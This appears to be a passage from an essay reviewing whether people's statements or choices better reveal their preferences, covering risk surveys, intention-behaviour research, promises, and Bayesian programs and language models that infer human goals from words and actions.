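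Reports also provide evidence that is hard to get from choices. We can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she wants, but her order shows only what she wants at the table. We can also ask people how sure they are. In one experiment, people who chose index funds with high fees were less confident in their choice than people who chose similar funds with low fees, so low confidence may help identify mistaken choices.

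People who say they should save more or smoke less may exaggerate how much they want to change, because that is the respectable answer. Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments offer advice only where several methods agree, and leave people free to ignore it. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an error, as when experts and survey respondents both repeat the conventional wisdom.

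### Asking people whether they take risks

Research on attitudes to risk gives some of the strongest evidence that words can be more informative than choices. Researchers may ask people how willing they are to take risks, or how often they smoke, drink or gamble. They may instead give people a task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst.

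In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues published a study of about 1,500 people who had completed 39 of these measures. They looked for a general factor, a single score that captures what the measures have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that the researchers' model explained. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. Scores on the tasks were much less stable and contributed little to the general factor, which came mainly from what people said about themselves.

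A much larger analysis also found that the tasks are unstable, but it gave weaker support for a general attitude to risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. Reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error, was an estimated 0.61 for stated attitudes, 0.60 for reports of how often people took risks, and 0.25 for tasks. But measures of different kinds correlated at only about 0.1 or less on average.

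The unreliable tasks can't fully explain these low correlations. If a stated attitude and a task measured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be

√(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39

and correcting a correlation of 0.1 for the random error raises it only to about 0.26. So someone's choices between lotteries and her description of herself seem to reflect largely different things. Nor can we assume that the description is correct because it is stable, since a person could have the same mistaken view of herself for years.

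One problem is that the tasks also measure how well people handle numbers. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that the relation between people's abilities and their apparent attitude to risk varied greatly with the design of the task. This can happen when confused people choose at random. Suppose a cautious woman would choose the safe option in eight out of ten questions if she understood them. If she chooses at random, she will choose it about five times and look bolder than she is. In another task, where the risks are so favourable that she would choose the safe option only twice, choosing at random will make her look more timid than she is.

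People answering a general question about risk can draw on much more evidence about themselves than a lottery task collects. For *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked more than 3,000 people how willing they were to take risks and why they had given that answer. Respondents tended to describe important choices they had made, and strangers who read these explanations reached similar conclusions about how willing they were to take risks. So when a stated attitude does better than a lottery task, it may be because the person is summarising years of real choices, while the task records a few minutes of artificial ones. That is still a reason to ask people, but it doesn't show that they know their attitude to risk by looking inward.

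Stated attitudes are also somewhat related to how people behave outside the laboratory. In 2011, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues compared different survey questions about risk, using answers from about 22,000 Germans. A general question about willingness to take risks was the best overall predictor of whether people held shares, were self-employed, smoked or played sports. In a separate experiment with 450 people, answers to this question also predicted choices between lotteries with real prizes. But the survey relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, so someone who likes to seem daring might have exaggerated both her attitude and her behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues say too few studies have tested predictions against objective records, such as hospital visits and investment portfolios.

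### Whether a preference is more than a pattern of choices

Some economists would say that it makes no sense to ask whether Ana's £40 or her £15 shows her true preference. In their view, saying that someone prefers one thing to another only describes what she chooses in certain circumstances. Philosophers call this behaviourism about preferences. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the opposing view that preferences are real states that help cause choices.

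Dietrich and List separate two claims that supporters of revealed preference often make together: that economists should use only choices as evidence, and that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Someone could accept the first without the second, just as archaeologists work from broken pots but want to learn about the people who used them. Dietrich and List argue for mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states, by comparing preferences to electrons. Scientists normally accept that whatever their best theories refer to exists, unless they have reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so they argue that we should provisionally accept that these exist too.

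Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes two further arguments against behaviourism. First, if preferences are only patterns of choice, they can't explain choices, because "she chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would mean only that she chose it because she chose it. Second, we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing beliefs, as with Ana's umbrella. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado.

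Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists must consider mental states when they describe a person's options. They can say that Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado, and still treat the preference as a pattern of choices. This answers the argument about beliefs, but even a behaviourist should then want to know what Sam thought was on the spoon, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. Schipper's *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) goes further, arguing that standard economics already has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal.

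Beck also discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm in a meeting. An economist can describe her choices with one consistent ranking only by including options such as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed preferences before they choose. Beck replies that a state can play the role of a preference without anyone knowing how it works internally, and rejects Thoma's assumptions about what that role requires. But if Thoma is right about how people decide, the comparison with electrons is weaker than it looks, because the rankings in economic theory may not correspond to anything in the person.

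Who is right may not matter for predicting sales, but it matters more for the savings plans. A behaviourist can accurately report that employees join when joining is the default and stay out when it isn't. But an employer who wants to choose the default that suits employees also needs to know what they want, which this description leaves out.

### Answers that people work out when asked

Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when they need one, from cues in the situation, rather than recalling one they already had. Ana may never have thought about what a clean river was worth to her until the interviewer asked.

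In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a smaller chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with real money in a Las Vegas casino. If choices and prices both revealed one existing preference, they should have favored the same bet.

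Irrelevant numbers can affect the answers too. Burone and Leitner (2025) asked people online whether they would pay a certain amount for better health. Varying the first amount mentioned changed how much people said they would pay. Some may have treated the first amount as a hint about a reasonable price, but that would also mean they didn't have a firm figure in mind.

Such results are consistent with people having some preferences before anyone asks. In the experiment in which people's social security numbers affected their offers, nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. They seem to have had a definite ranking but no definite prices. The economist Charles Plott has suggested that people discover stable preferences through practice. A test could give people different starting figures and let them choose repeatedly, with feedback but no information about other people's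 prices. If they were discovering values they already had, their figures should move closer together. If the gap remained after long practice, it would be more plausible that the starting figures had helped create the values.

Ana might therefore have wanted a clean river all along, and wanted it more than a new car park, even if there was no exact sum she would have paid for it. In that case, neither her £40 nor her £15 misreports a sum she already had in mind, and averaging them would not bring a researcher closer to one.

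## Stated intentions, promises and later conduct

If Ana says that she will walk to the station tomorrow, others can check whether she does. It is harder to check her statement that she would pay £40 for a clean river, because nobody may ever ask her for the money. Psychologists have compared stated intentions with later conduct in hundreds of studies, and they find that intentions predict conduct moderately well. The results are hard to interpret because an honest person may learn something new before the time comes to act, and because some philosophers think that stating an intention changes what the speaker goes on to do.

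### How often people do what they said

In 2002, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled earlier reviews covering 422 studies that measured people's intentions and then their behaviour. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the average correlation as 0.53, so differences in intention accounted for about 28 per cent of the differences in behaviour. A newer summary, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), puts the correlation at 0.42 across 465 studies, which lowers that share to about 18 per cent. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41.

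Some of this correlation arises because people keep doing what they did before. Someone who ran every week last month will probably say she intends to run, and she probably will, but we could have predicted that without asking her. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, Conner and Norman report a correlation of only 0.22.

*Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 46 per cent of people who intended to exercise didn't. People who say they won't do something are often more predictable. The National Cancer Institute's *Description & Theoretical Background* notes that people who say they don't intend to go for cancer screening very seldom go. So most of the gap between intentions and behaviour comes from people who say they will do something and then don't.

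None of this shows that intentions cause behaviour. To test whether they do, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. The typical person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent. Later reviews of exercise and diet also found smaller effects on behaviour than on intentions, and in one review of 11 exercise experiments the effect on behaviour was 0.15 standard deviations.

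Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had hardly changed intentions, and behaviour still rose by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour.

### Why people don't follow through

A person may fail to do what she said she intended because she forgot, found the task harder than she expected, or gave in to temptation. If she forgot, we learn almost nothing about what she wants. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to do what they intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when something else divided their attention. If she gave in to temptation, we face the usual choice between saying that she wanted the tempting thing more and saying that she made a mistake.

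Someone who doesn't do what she said she would may have changed her mind. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study of daily intentions to exercise in which 71 per cent of the variation was within the same person from day to day. A survey can therefore record people's intentions accurately in January and still predict their behaviour in February poorly. Conner and Norman describe a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at about 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among those with unstable ones.

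Part of the gap between intention and behavior comes from the questions researchers ask. They may ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then count her minutes of activity in a single week. Jekauc and colleagues point out that this mismatch makes the link between the two look weaker than it is. A better method is to ask her each day whether she will go to Friday's fitness class, and then see whether she does.

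### Honest answers that turn out wrong

Even someone who forgets nothing and knows herself perfectly will sometimes say she will do one thing and then do another. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how large the gap between stated intentions and behavior could be in what he called the best case. He assumed that people know their true chance of acting, given the information they have when surveyed, and say they will act if that chance is above a half.

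Suppose a college asks 100 people in spring whether they will take an evening class in autumn. Sixty of them have a 60 per cent chance of enrolling, depending on their shifts and their children, and they say yes. The other 40 have a 20 per cent chance and say no. In autumn, about 36 of the first group and 8 of the second enrol. Everyone gave the best answer they could, but the college may suspect that the 24 or so who said yes and didn't enrol were just being polite.

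If the college has only the yes-or-no answers, it knows that each yes stands for a chance of at least a half and each no for a chance of at most a half. The number who enrol could then be anything from

60 × 0.5 = 30 to 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5 = 80

and this range is always half as wide as the whole group. If the college had asked for percentages, it could have calculated

60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2 = 44

without knowing anything about how people decide. Both calculations assume that people's lives go differently from one another. If a new bus timetable makes the class impossible to reach, nobody will enrol, however well they judged their chances in spring.

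Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, had already suspected that the form of the question was the main reason surveys of buying plans forecast purchases so poorly, and proposed asking for probabilities. Demographers treated any mismatch between intentions and births as something to explain. In 1970, 40.5 per cent of the women in an American survey said they intended to have more children, and 34 per cent had more in the next five years. The survey's analysts suggested that the women had failed to foresee how bad the times would be. On Manski's assumptions, the women could have known their odds perfectly and anywhere between about 20 and 70 per cent of them could still have had more children.

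In the best case, people who say yes should follow through at least half the time. Of the people who intended to exercise, 54 per cent did, so the gap between intention and behaviour doesn't by itself show that anyone was insincere, or even too optimistic. Other groups followed through less than half the time. Manski looked at about 10,000 young men and a similar number of young women who said in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing a year later. Of the men who expected to be working, 80 per cent were. But only about 16 per cent of the people who expected to be taking a vocational course were taking one, and only 9 per cent of the men who expected to be homemakers later said they were.

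Manski deliberately did not explain these failures. Insincerity is only one possible explanation, because the best case requires people to be accurate as well as honest. Many may have sincerely overestimated their chances, or said "expect" when they meant that they would like to do something.

### Forecasts and preferences

An intention is also an unreliable guide to what someone wants now. Manski compares two questions that pollsters ask: "For whom do you expect to vote?" and "For whom would you vote if the election were held today?" In his example, a candidate is about to have a medical examination, and a voter will support her only if she is healthy. Say the voter thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she is. He prefers her to her rival by 1 unit if she is healthy, and prefers the rival by 3 units if she is ill. He expects to vote for her, because she is probably healthy. If he had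 to vote today, though, her average advantage would be

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so he would choose the rival. Both answers are honest, and together they tell us more than either does alone. If we assume that he maximises expected utility, they show that he thinks he will probably come to prefer her but has more to lose if he is wrong.

Most survey questions leave out things that people would know when choosing, such as an examination result. People fill the gap with their own expectations, so their answers mix what they want with what they think will happen. This is another reason for caution about hypothetical payments. Manski recommends asking people for the percentage chance that they would make a given choice here too. In a small poll before the American election of 2000, two people said that they would vote for Bush if the election were that day, but one gave a 60 per cent chance of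 actually voting for him and the other gave 40. The percentages show how unsure they were, but not whether they were unsure about the candidates, the coming weeks or themselves.

### Stating an intention as making a commitment

So far we have treated a stated intention as a forecast, but the philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that it normally expresses a decision. If someone asks Ana whether she will walk to the station, she normally considers whether to walk, rather than studying her own habits as an onlooker would. Moran calls the resulting statement an avowal. He contrasts it with what a patient might say in psychoanalysis when she accepts on the analyst's evidence that she has a certain attitude but can't endorse that attitude from her own point of view.

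Victoria McGeer argues that someone who says what she wants or intends takes on a responsibility to live up to it, and that people often turn out to be right about themselves because they then act in ways that fit what they said. Tadeusz Zawidzki argues in *Mindshaping* (2013) that people manage to understand one another at all because they teach, correct and criticise one another, and themselves, until they behave in ways that others can easily interpret. If Ana has told her friends that she will walk, they will expect her to, which gives her a reason to do it.

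If this is right, speech reduces ambiguity in a way the earlier sections left out. Ana's words may be weak evidence of what she wanted before she spoke but still narrow down what she will do afterwards. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since whatever Ana does to keep her word is already part of her policy. The commitment view is about how real people become easier to predict for neighbours who already share assumptions about what words commit a speaker to.

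The more people act to fit their words, the less their later conduct confirms that the words were true when they spoke them. If Ana says she will walk to the station and then walks there in the rain, she may have wanted to walk, or she may have wanted to take the bus and walked because she had said she would.

### What happens when researchers merely ask

If stating an intention commits people to it, people who are asked about their intentions should behave differently from people who are not. Psychologists call this difference the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 published tests in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* and found an average effect of 0.24 standard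 deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who act from, for example, 50 per cent to about 60 per cent.

That estimate is probably too high. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, which would raise the share from 50 to between 52 and 53 per cent. It also found signs that researchers had published successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones. In the six trials with plans registered in advance, the effect was −0.02, effectively zero. The trials covered only health, and some also asked about attitudes or past behaviour, so a larger effect may exist elsewhere. But this effect is not reliable support for the commitment view.

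The results don't clearly support the commitment explanation either. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for things that are easy to do and people approve of. We would expect this whether people were living up to what they had said or the question had simply reminded them. They also rated how uncomfortable people would probably feel about acting against their own predictions, but these ratings did little to explain where the effect was large.

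But the trials are a weak test of the philosophers' claim. A person who ticks a box on a form hasn't told anyone who will hold her to it. Many people in the questioned groups never returned the form, and some of those who did presumably said no. In a fairer test, people would state their intentions to someone with a stake in what they do.

### Promises

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg ran such a test in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Participants played in anonymous pairs. The first player could end the game, in which case both received 5 dollars, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could either take 14 dollars and leave the first with nothing, or cooperate, taking 10 dollars and giving the first a five-in-six chance of 12 dollars. A first player who got nothing therefore couldn't be sure that the other had been selfish.

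When the players couldn't communicate, 44 per cent of the second players chose to cooperate. When the second player could first write the other a message, 67 per cent did. The share of first players who took the risk of trusting them also rose, from 56 to 74 per cent. The messages were free to send and nobody could enforce them. The comparison includes every second player who had the chance to write, whether or not they promised anything, so the increase can't be explained by cooperative people being more willing to make promises.

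Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people kept their promises mainly because they felt guilty about letting down someone who was counting on them. Christoph Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate this guilt from a wish to keep one's word. Pairs of people exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. Many of these new partners had received a promise from someone else, so they expected as much as the original partners did. Deciders cooperated 73 per cent of the time when they had made a promise to their partner, and 54 per cent of the time when their new partner had received a promise from someone else. If only the partner's expectations mattered, the two figures should have been about the same.

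Once someone has made a promise, the recipient's expectations seem to affect whether they keep it. In 2017, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how far recipients could rely on a promise, and people kept their word more often when recipients had more reason to rely on it. This fits well with McGeer and Zawidzki's account, in which a commitment gets much of its force from the people who hold the speaker to it.

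A promise made to someone changes conduct far more than answering a survey question does. But conduct after a promise reveals little about the person's other wants. A second player who cooperates after promising may care about the partner's earnings, or may care only about money and not breaking promises. We could tell these apart by watching what the same person does without having promised, which is how Vanberg and the others learned that promises matter. Even so, 27 per cent of Vanberg's promisers broke their promises within minutes when doing so paid them 4 euros.

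### When words don't bind

People often state intentions without committing to them. Someone who says "I must read Proust one day" sets no date, and nobody will hold them to it. Surveys often record intentions of this kind. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people for describing its results as motivating action on climate change when it had measured only intentions to act. Standard wording can also weaken a promise. When Charness and Dufwenberg later let players send only a ready-made promise or a blank message, the promise had much less effect than the messages people had written themselves.

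Announcing an intention can even make someone less likely to act. Sheeran and Webb describe experiments by Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues on intentions that serve an identity, such as being a good lawyer. When other people noticed such an intention, the person did less to carry it out, apparently because the recognition already made her feel like the person she wanted to be. The commitment view predicts the opposite, so its defenders need to explain why an audience sometimes rewards a speaker for stating an intention instead of holding her to it.

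People can sincerely resolve to do something and still fail. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds himself near the tables again. Observing himself, he has good evidence that he will play. But he also has to decide whether to play, and in deciding he can't treat his resolution as a fact that will hold him back, because it has force only if he renews it. An onlooker who hears him renew it for the tenth time should predict that he will gamble, but can't tell from that prediction whether he wants to. Similarly, the employees who planned to save more almost never did, but we can't tell from this whether they wanted to.

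The view is least useful for explaining past motives. If Ana says that she will take her umbrella tomorrow, she can make that true by taking it, but nothing she does now can make it true that she took it yesterday because of the forecast. People often give sincere but false accounts of their past reasons. These accounts may still affect what they do next. In a 2014 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of faces, secretly handed them the face they had rejected, and later had them choose again. Those who had accepted the swapped face as their own choice became more likely to choose it the second time. An observer who saw only the second choice would have taken it to confirm that they had preferred that face from the start.

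## Programs that infer goals from words and actions

Someone carrying a heavy box who says "Could you get the door?" expects the listener to see where she is heading and open the right door. Computer scientists have written programs that similarly interpret people by combining what they say with what they do. The designers have to build in assumptions about how people plan and speak, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. The programs show how much words can add given those assumptions, and what can happen when the assumptions are wrong.

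### Working backwards from a plan

Most of these programs use Bayesian inverse planning. The program starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each goal the person might have. It also has a model of planning, which gives the probability of each action for a person with that goal. This is usually a version of the formula from the umbrella example, in which people do a thing more often the better it is for them. Finally, a model of speech gives the probability of each sentence for a person with that goal and plan. When the person acts and speaks, the program calculates

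P(goal) × P(action | goal) × P(words | goal and plan)

for every goal, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Ana is cooking with a helper. The helper knows that she is making pancakes, an omelette or a fruit salad, and considers the three equally likely. Ana takes the eggs out of the fridge and says, "Could you pass me the sugar?" The pancakes need both, the omelette needs only the eggs, and the salad needs only the sugar.

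| Goal | Chance she takes the eggs | Chance she asks for sugar | Product | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 86% |
| Omelette | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 4% |
| Fruit salad | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10% |

Based on the eggs alone, pancakes and an omelette would each have a 47 per cent chance. Based on the request alone, pancakes and fruit salad would each have a 49 per cent chance. Based on both, pancakes are by far the most likely. The 0.9 and 0.1 come from the umbrella formula, with βv set to 2.2 for someone who needs the eggs and −2.2 for someone who doesn't. The chances of asking for sugar are lower because even someone who needs it might ask for the flour first, or say nothing.

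### Mazes and dinner tables

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on a maze puzzle. A human player and a robot work together to get the player one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. At the start, the player can tell the robot what to do. For each gem, the program works out the best joint plan and picks out the steps the robot would need to be told about, such as unlocking a door. It then uses GPT-3, an early language model, to calculate how likely someone asking for those steps would be to use the player's words.

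In one maze, the player could reach the green gem without help, but the other three were behind a red door and a blue door. When the player asked the robot to unlock the blue door, the program immediately rated the yellow and blue gems, which were closer to that door, as more likely goals. A player who wanted the green gem would have had no reason to ask for anything. People who watched the same scene without the request still thought green was possible after the robot had picked up the blue key.

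Across 20 scenes, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 once it had the instruction, before anyone moved. Without the instruction, the average was 0.25, no better than guessing. Halfway through, the averages were 0.65 with the instruction and 0.55 without it, and by the end they were 0.99 and 0.98. In these scenes, the instruction mainly helped the program identify the goal sooner, because the actions eventually revealed it.

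A helper can't always wait that long. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a program that plays the robot's role. They gave it 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated home. In one of the home problems, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A good helper should bring three of each. The table shows the average probability the program assigned to the true goal.

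| Evidence used | Mazes | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people who tried the mazes gave the true goal a probability of 0.67 on average. The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the words and actions revealed, so the figures don't show how informative either is in ordinary life.

The program could often help without knowing the player's goal. In one maze with two red doors, the player asked for a red door to be unlocked, and the program chose the one that led to both of the gems she might have wanted. The program also had to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence about the player. Otherwise, if the robot had stood still so far, the program might infer that the player wanted something that needed no help.

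### Learning tastes from the way people ask

The researchers in both maze studies made up the instructions themselves, but Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) used words from real people in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They paired online workers to play a game about booking flights. One player got a secret list of likes and dislikes covering eight features, such as the airline and the price. In the first round, this player saw three flights and described the best one so that the partner could try to choose it. In later rounds, the partner could guess or ask for another description, and the pair scored more if the partner guessed correctly without asking. The 813 games produced 2,568 descriptions.

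Suppose a player says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. A program that considered only which flight she meant might infer that she likes expensive flights. But she mentioned the airline and left out the price, so she probably cares more about the airline, and may well prefer cheap flights otherwise. Lin and colleagues therefore assumed that a speaker has two aims, which they weighted equally:

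P(words | tastes) = ½ × P(words, if she is picking out the best flight) + ½ × P(words, if she is describing her tastes)

They tested the program on 1,000 new sets of three flights. It found the player's best flight 59.1 per cent of the time when it took her words both as a description of her tastes and as a way of indicating a flight, 57.8 per cent when it took them only as a description of her tastes, and 52.8 per cent when it considered only which flight she meant. Guessing would be right a third of the time. A program that knew three of her eight tastes exactly, and nothing about the other five, would be right about 60 per cent of the time.

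Players' words were most useful early in a game. Players tended to keep mentioning the features they felt most strongly about, whereas the program could also learn about other features from each new flight they wanted. It is also hard to tell a speaker's aim. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be pointing to that flight. When the researchers let the program use whichever reading turned out better in each round, its accuracy rose to 62.9 per cent.

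These results probably slightly overstate how well the method works, because Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the partners had understood each other best.

### Claims about what someone believes

In the mazes and the flight game, the speaker knew all the relevant facts, so the programs only had to infer what she wanted. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hid the keys in boxes, so a player could be wrong about where they were. They asked 42 people to watch the player and write sentences about the player's beliefs, and about 200 others to rate how likely some of those sentences were to be true. The sentences are onlookers' claims, not self-reports, but interpreting either requires some account of how beliefs show in behavior.

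The program infers the player's goal and beliefs together. For example, if she walks past box 1 to look in box 2, she probably doesn't expect to find the key she needs in box 1. The program also translates each sentence into a claim about probability. "The player believes the key is in box 1" is true if she thinks this is at least 75 per cent likely. The threshold is 20 per cent for "might" and 95 per cent for "must". The researchers chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings.

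The program's answers correlated with the ratings at 0.76. When the researchers removed its assumption that the player plans ahead, the correlation fell to 0.40, and when they made it assume that her beliefs were always true, it fell to 0.10. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, also assumed true beliefs, but its player always knew where the keys were. It reported a correlation of 0.92. A program can score very well when people fit its assumptions and much worse when they don't, so its score in one setting is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

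### Programs without a list of goals

A cook can make countless dishes from the same ingredients, so a program that starts with four possible goals isn't much use in a real kitchen. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a language model suggest possible dishes and revise them as the cook spoke and acted. The robot can also ask questions, such as whether the cook wants something warm or chilled. To decide when to ask, it measures its uncertainty as

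H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the probability of each goal, and compares this with the greatest uncertainty possible for that number of goals. It asks if the ratio is higher than the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and then declines.

In Ana's kitchen, the ratio would be 79 per cent after she took the eggs and 44 per cent after she also asked for sugar. If interrupting her were worthwhile only when the ratio was above 60 per cent, the robot would ask what she was making in the first case but not the second. In cooking tests, most of them simulated, Ghose and colleagues' program made significantly fewer mistakes than programs that used only words or only actions.

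A robot can also learn a person's goal by steering them towards a choice that reveals it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, point out that pancakes and muffins begin similarly, so watching someone mix batter won't show which she is making. Their robot steers people towards moments when different goals require different next steps. They tested it in cooking and in hide-and-seek, where the person is an opponent. In simulations of hide-and-seek, the robot caught the hider sooner than robots that searched at random or only chased. This could help when nobody can trust what a person says. But the robot started with a list of goals and ways to pursue each, and the researchers assumed that people wouldn't change goals halfway.

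Other recent programs use language models for parts of the method that researchers used to write by hand. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate how likely each action is for someone with a given goal and belief. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses one to generate other actions a person could have taken. This lets the programs handle many more situations, but it makes their assumptions about people harder to check, because those assumptions are inside a language model instead of a formula that people can read.

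Language models can also infer goals from words and actions on their own. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could name preferences that a simulated person had never stated. The models received three records of the person's past behaviour and a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple", and had to identify the relevant preference, such as washing fruit before eating it. GPT-5.5 was right 85 per cent of the time when working from written records, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was right 58 per cent of the time when working from video.

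Part of this success came from knowing what people in general prefer. Without any records of the person's behaviour, GPT-5.5 got 50 per cent of preferences right. On matters such as where to store things, for which common sense often suggests an answer, it scored 82 per cent without the records and 92 per cent with them. On the order of tasks, the records raised its score from 19 to 78 per cent. Questions about task order are therefore a much better test of whether a model can learn about a particular person.

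### What counts as a right answer

Some of these studies compared the program's answers with goals the researchers had assigned, some with human observers' judgements, and some with both.

| Study | What the program takes for granted | What the researchers compared its answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues on teams | Four equally likely goals; players who plan almost perfectly; a speaker who asks for steps in the best plan | Assigned goals and human observers |
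| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on helping | A fixed list of equally likely goals; a nearly rational person; a speaker who asks for steps in a shared plan | Assigned goals and, for the mazes, human observers |
| Ying and colleagues on beliefs | Four goals and a limited set of beliefs; a nearly rational player; fixed thresholds for words such as "might" | Human observers |
| Lin and colleagues on flights | Eight tastes that simply add up; a speaker who wants the best flight and describes her tastes faithfully | Assigned tastes |
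| Ghose and colleagues on cooking | A language model's common sense about dishes; a cook who answers honestly | The intended dish |
| Xu and colleagues on unstated preferences | A person who follows the same rule in a new place | The rule built into the simulation |

Agreement with observers is poor evidence that a program has identified anyone's goal. In the team study, the program's answers correlated with the observers' at 0.965. But the observers presumably made the same assumption as the program, that players are sensible and their requests sincere, so the two could agree just as closely and both be wrong about a player who was neither. The correlation does show that the program interprets these scenes much as people do, which was one of the researchers' aims.

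Agreement with assigned goals is better evidence, because the researchers know the goal without inferring it. It can even count against accounts that reverse people's goals, which ordinary observation can't rule out because nobody has a record of what people actually want in everyday life. For example, a program that assumed players work against their own wishes could predict their moves equally well, but it would conclude that a player heading for the blue gem wanted to avoid it, and the researchers could see that this was wrong.

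The maze scenes are a fairly easy test. Ying and colleagues produced many of the moves with planning software, so their program was partly inferring goals from behaviour that already fitted its model. The flight game is more convincing, because people chose the words and Lin and colleagues knew which tastes they were supposed to convey. It shows that a listener whose assumptions are roughly right can use what people say to narrow down their preferences considerably. But the players had an incentive to make somebody else's tastes clear. They might describe their own differently, and Lin and colleagues leave that question for future work.

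It can also be unclear whether a player has adopted the assigned goal. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the players were language models with instructions about what to value. The preferences researchers inferred from the players' choices sometimes differed from the instructions. The players may not have turned the instructions into choices as intended, the tasks may not have distinguished well between the preferences, or the researchers' model of decision-making may have been wrong. The same doubts could arise about a person playing a part in a game.

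### When people don't plan or speak as assumed

These programs can go wrong even when people are only slightly irrational. Ying and colleagues noticed that their program's answers about teams could change if the player stood still for a few extra steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made their program more flexible by treating β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their goals, as unknown. But their prior covers only positive values, so the program can allow for a careless player but not for one who consistently does the opposite of what she wants.

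*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a large error in what a program infers about her wants. The umbrella formula shows one way this can happen. With β = 1, someone who takes her umbrella on 99.9 per cent of mornings values having it at 6.9, and someone who takes it on 99.99 per cent values it at 9.2. Nobody would notice this difference in behaviour, but it raises the estimate by a third. Under some additional assumptions, the error in the inferred wants can grow only in proportion to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better models of people also consistently gave better estimates. However, the analysis excludes cases in which several sets of wants fit the behaviour equally well.

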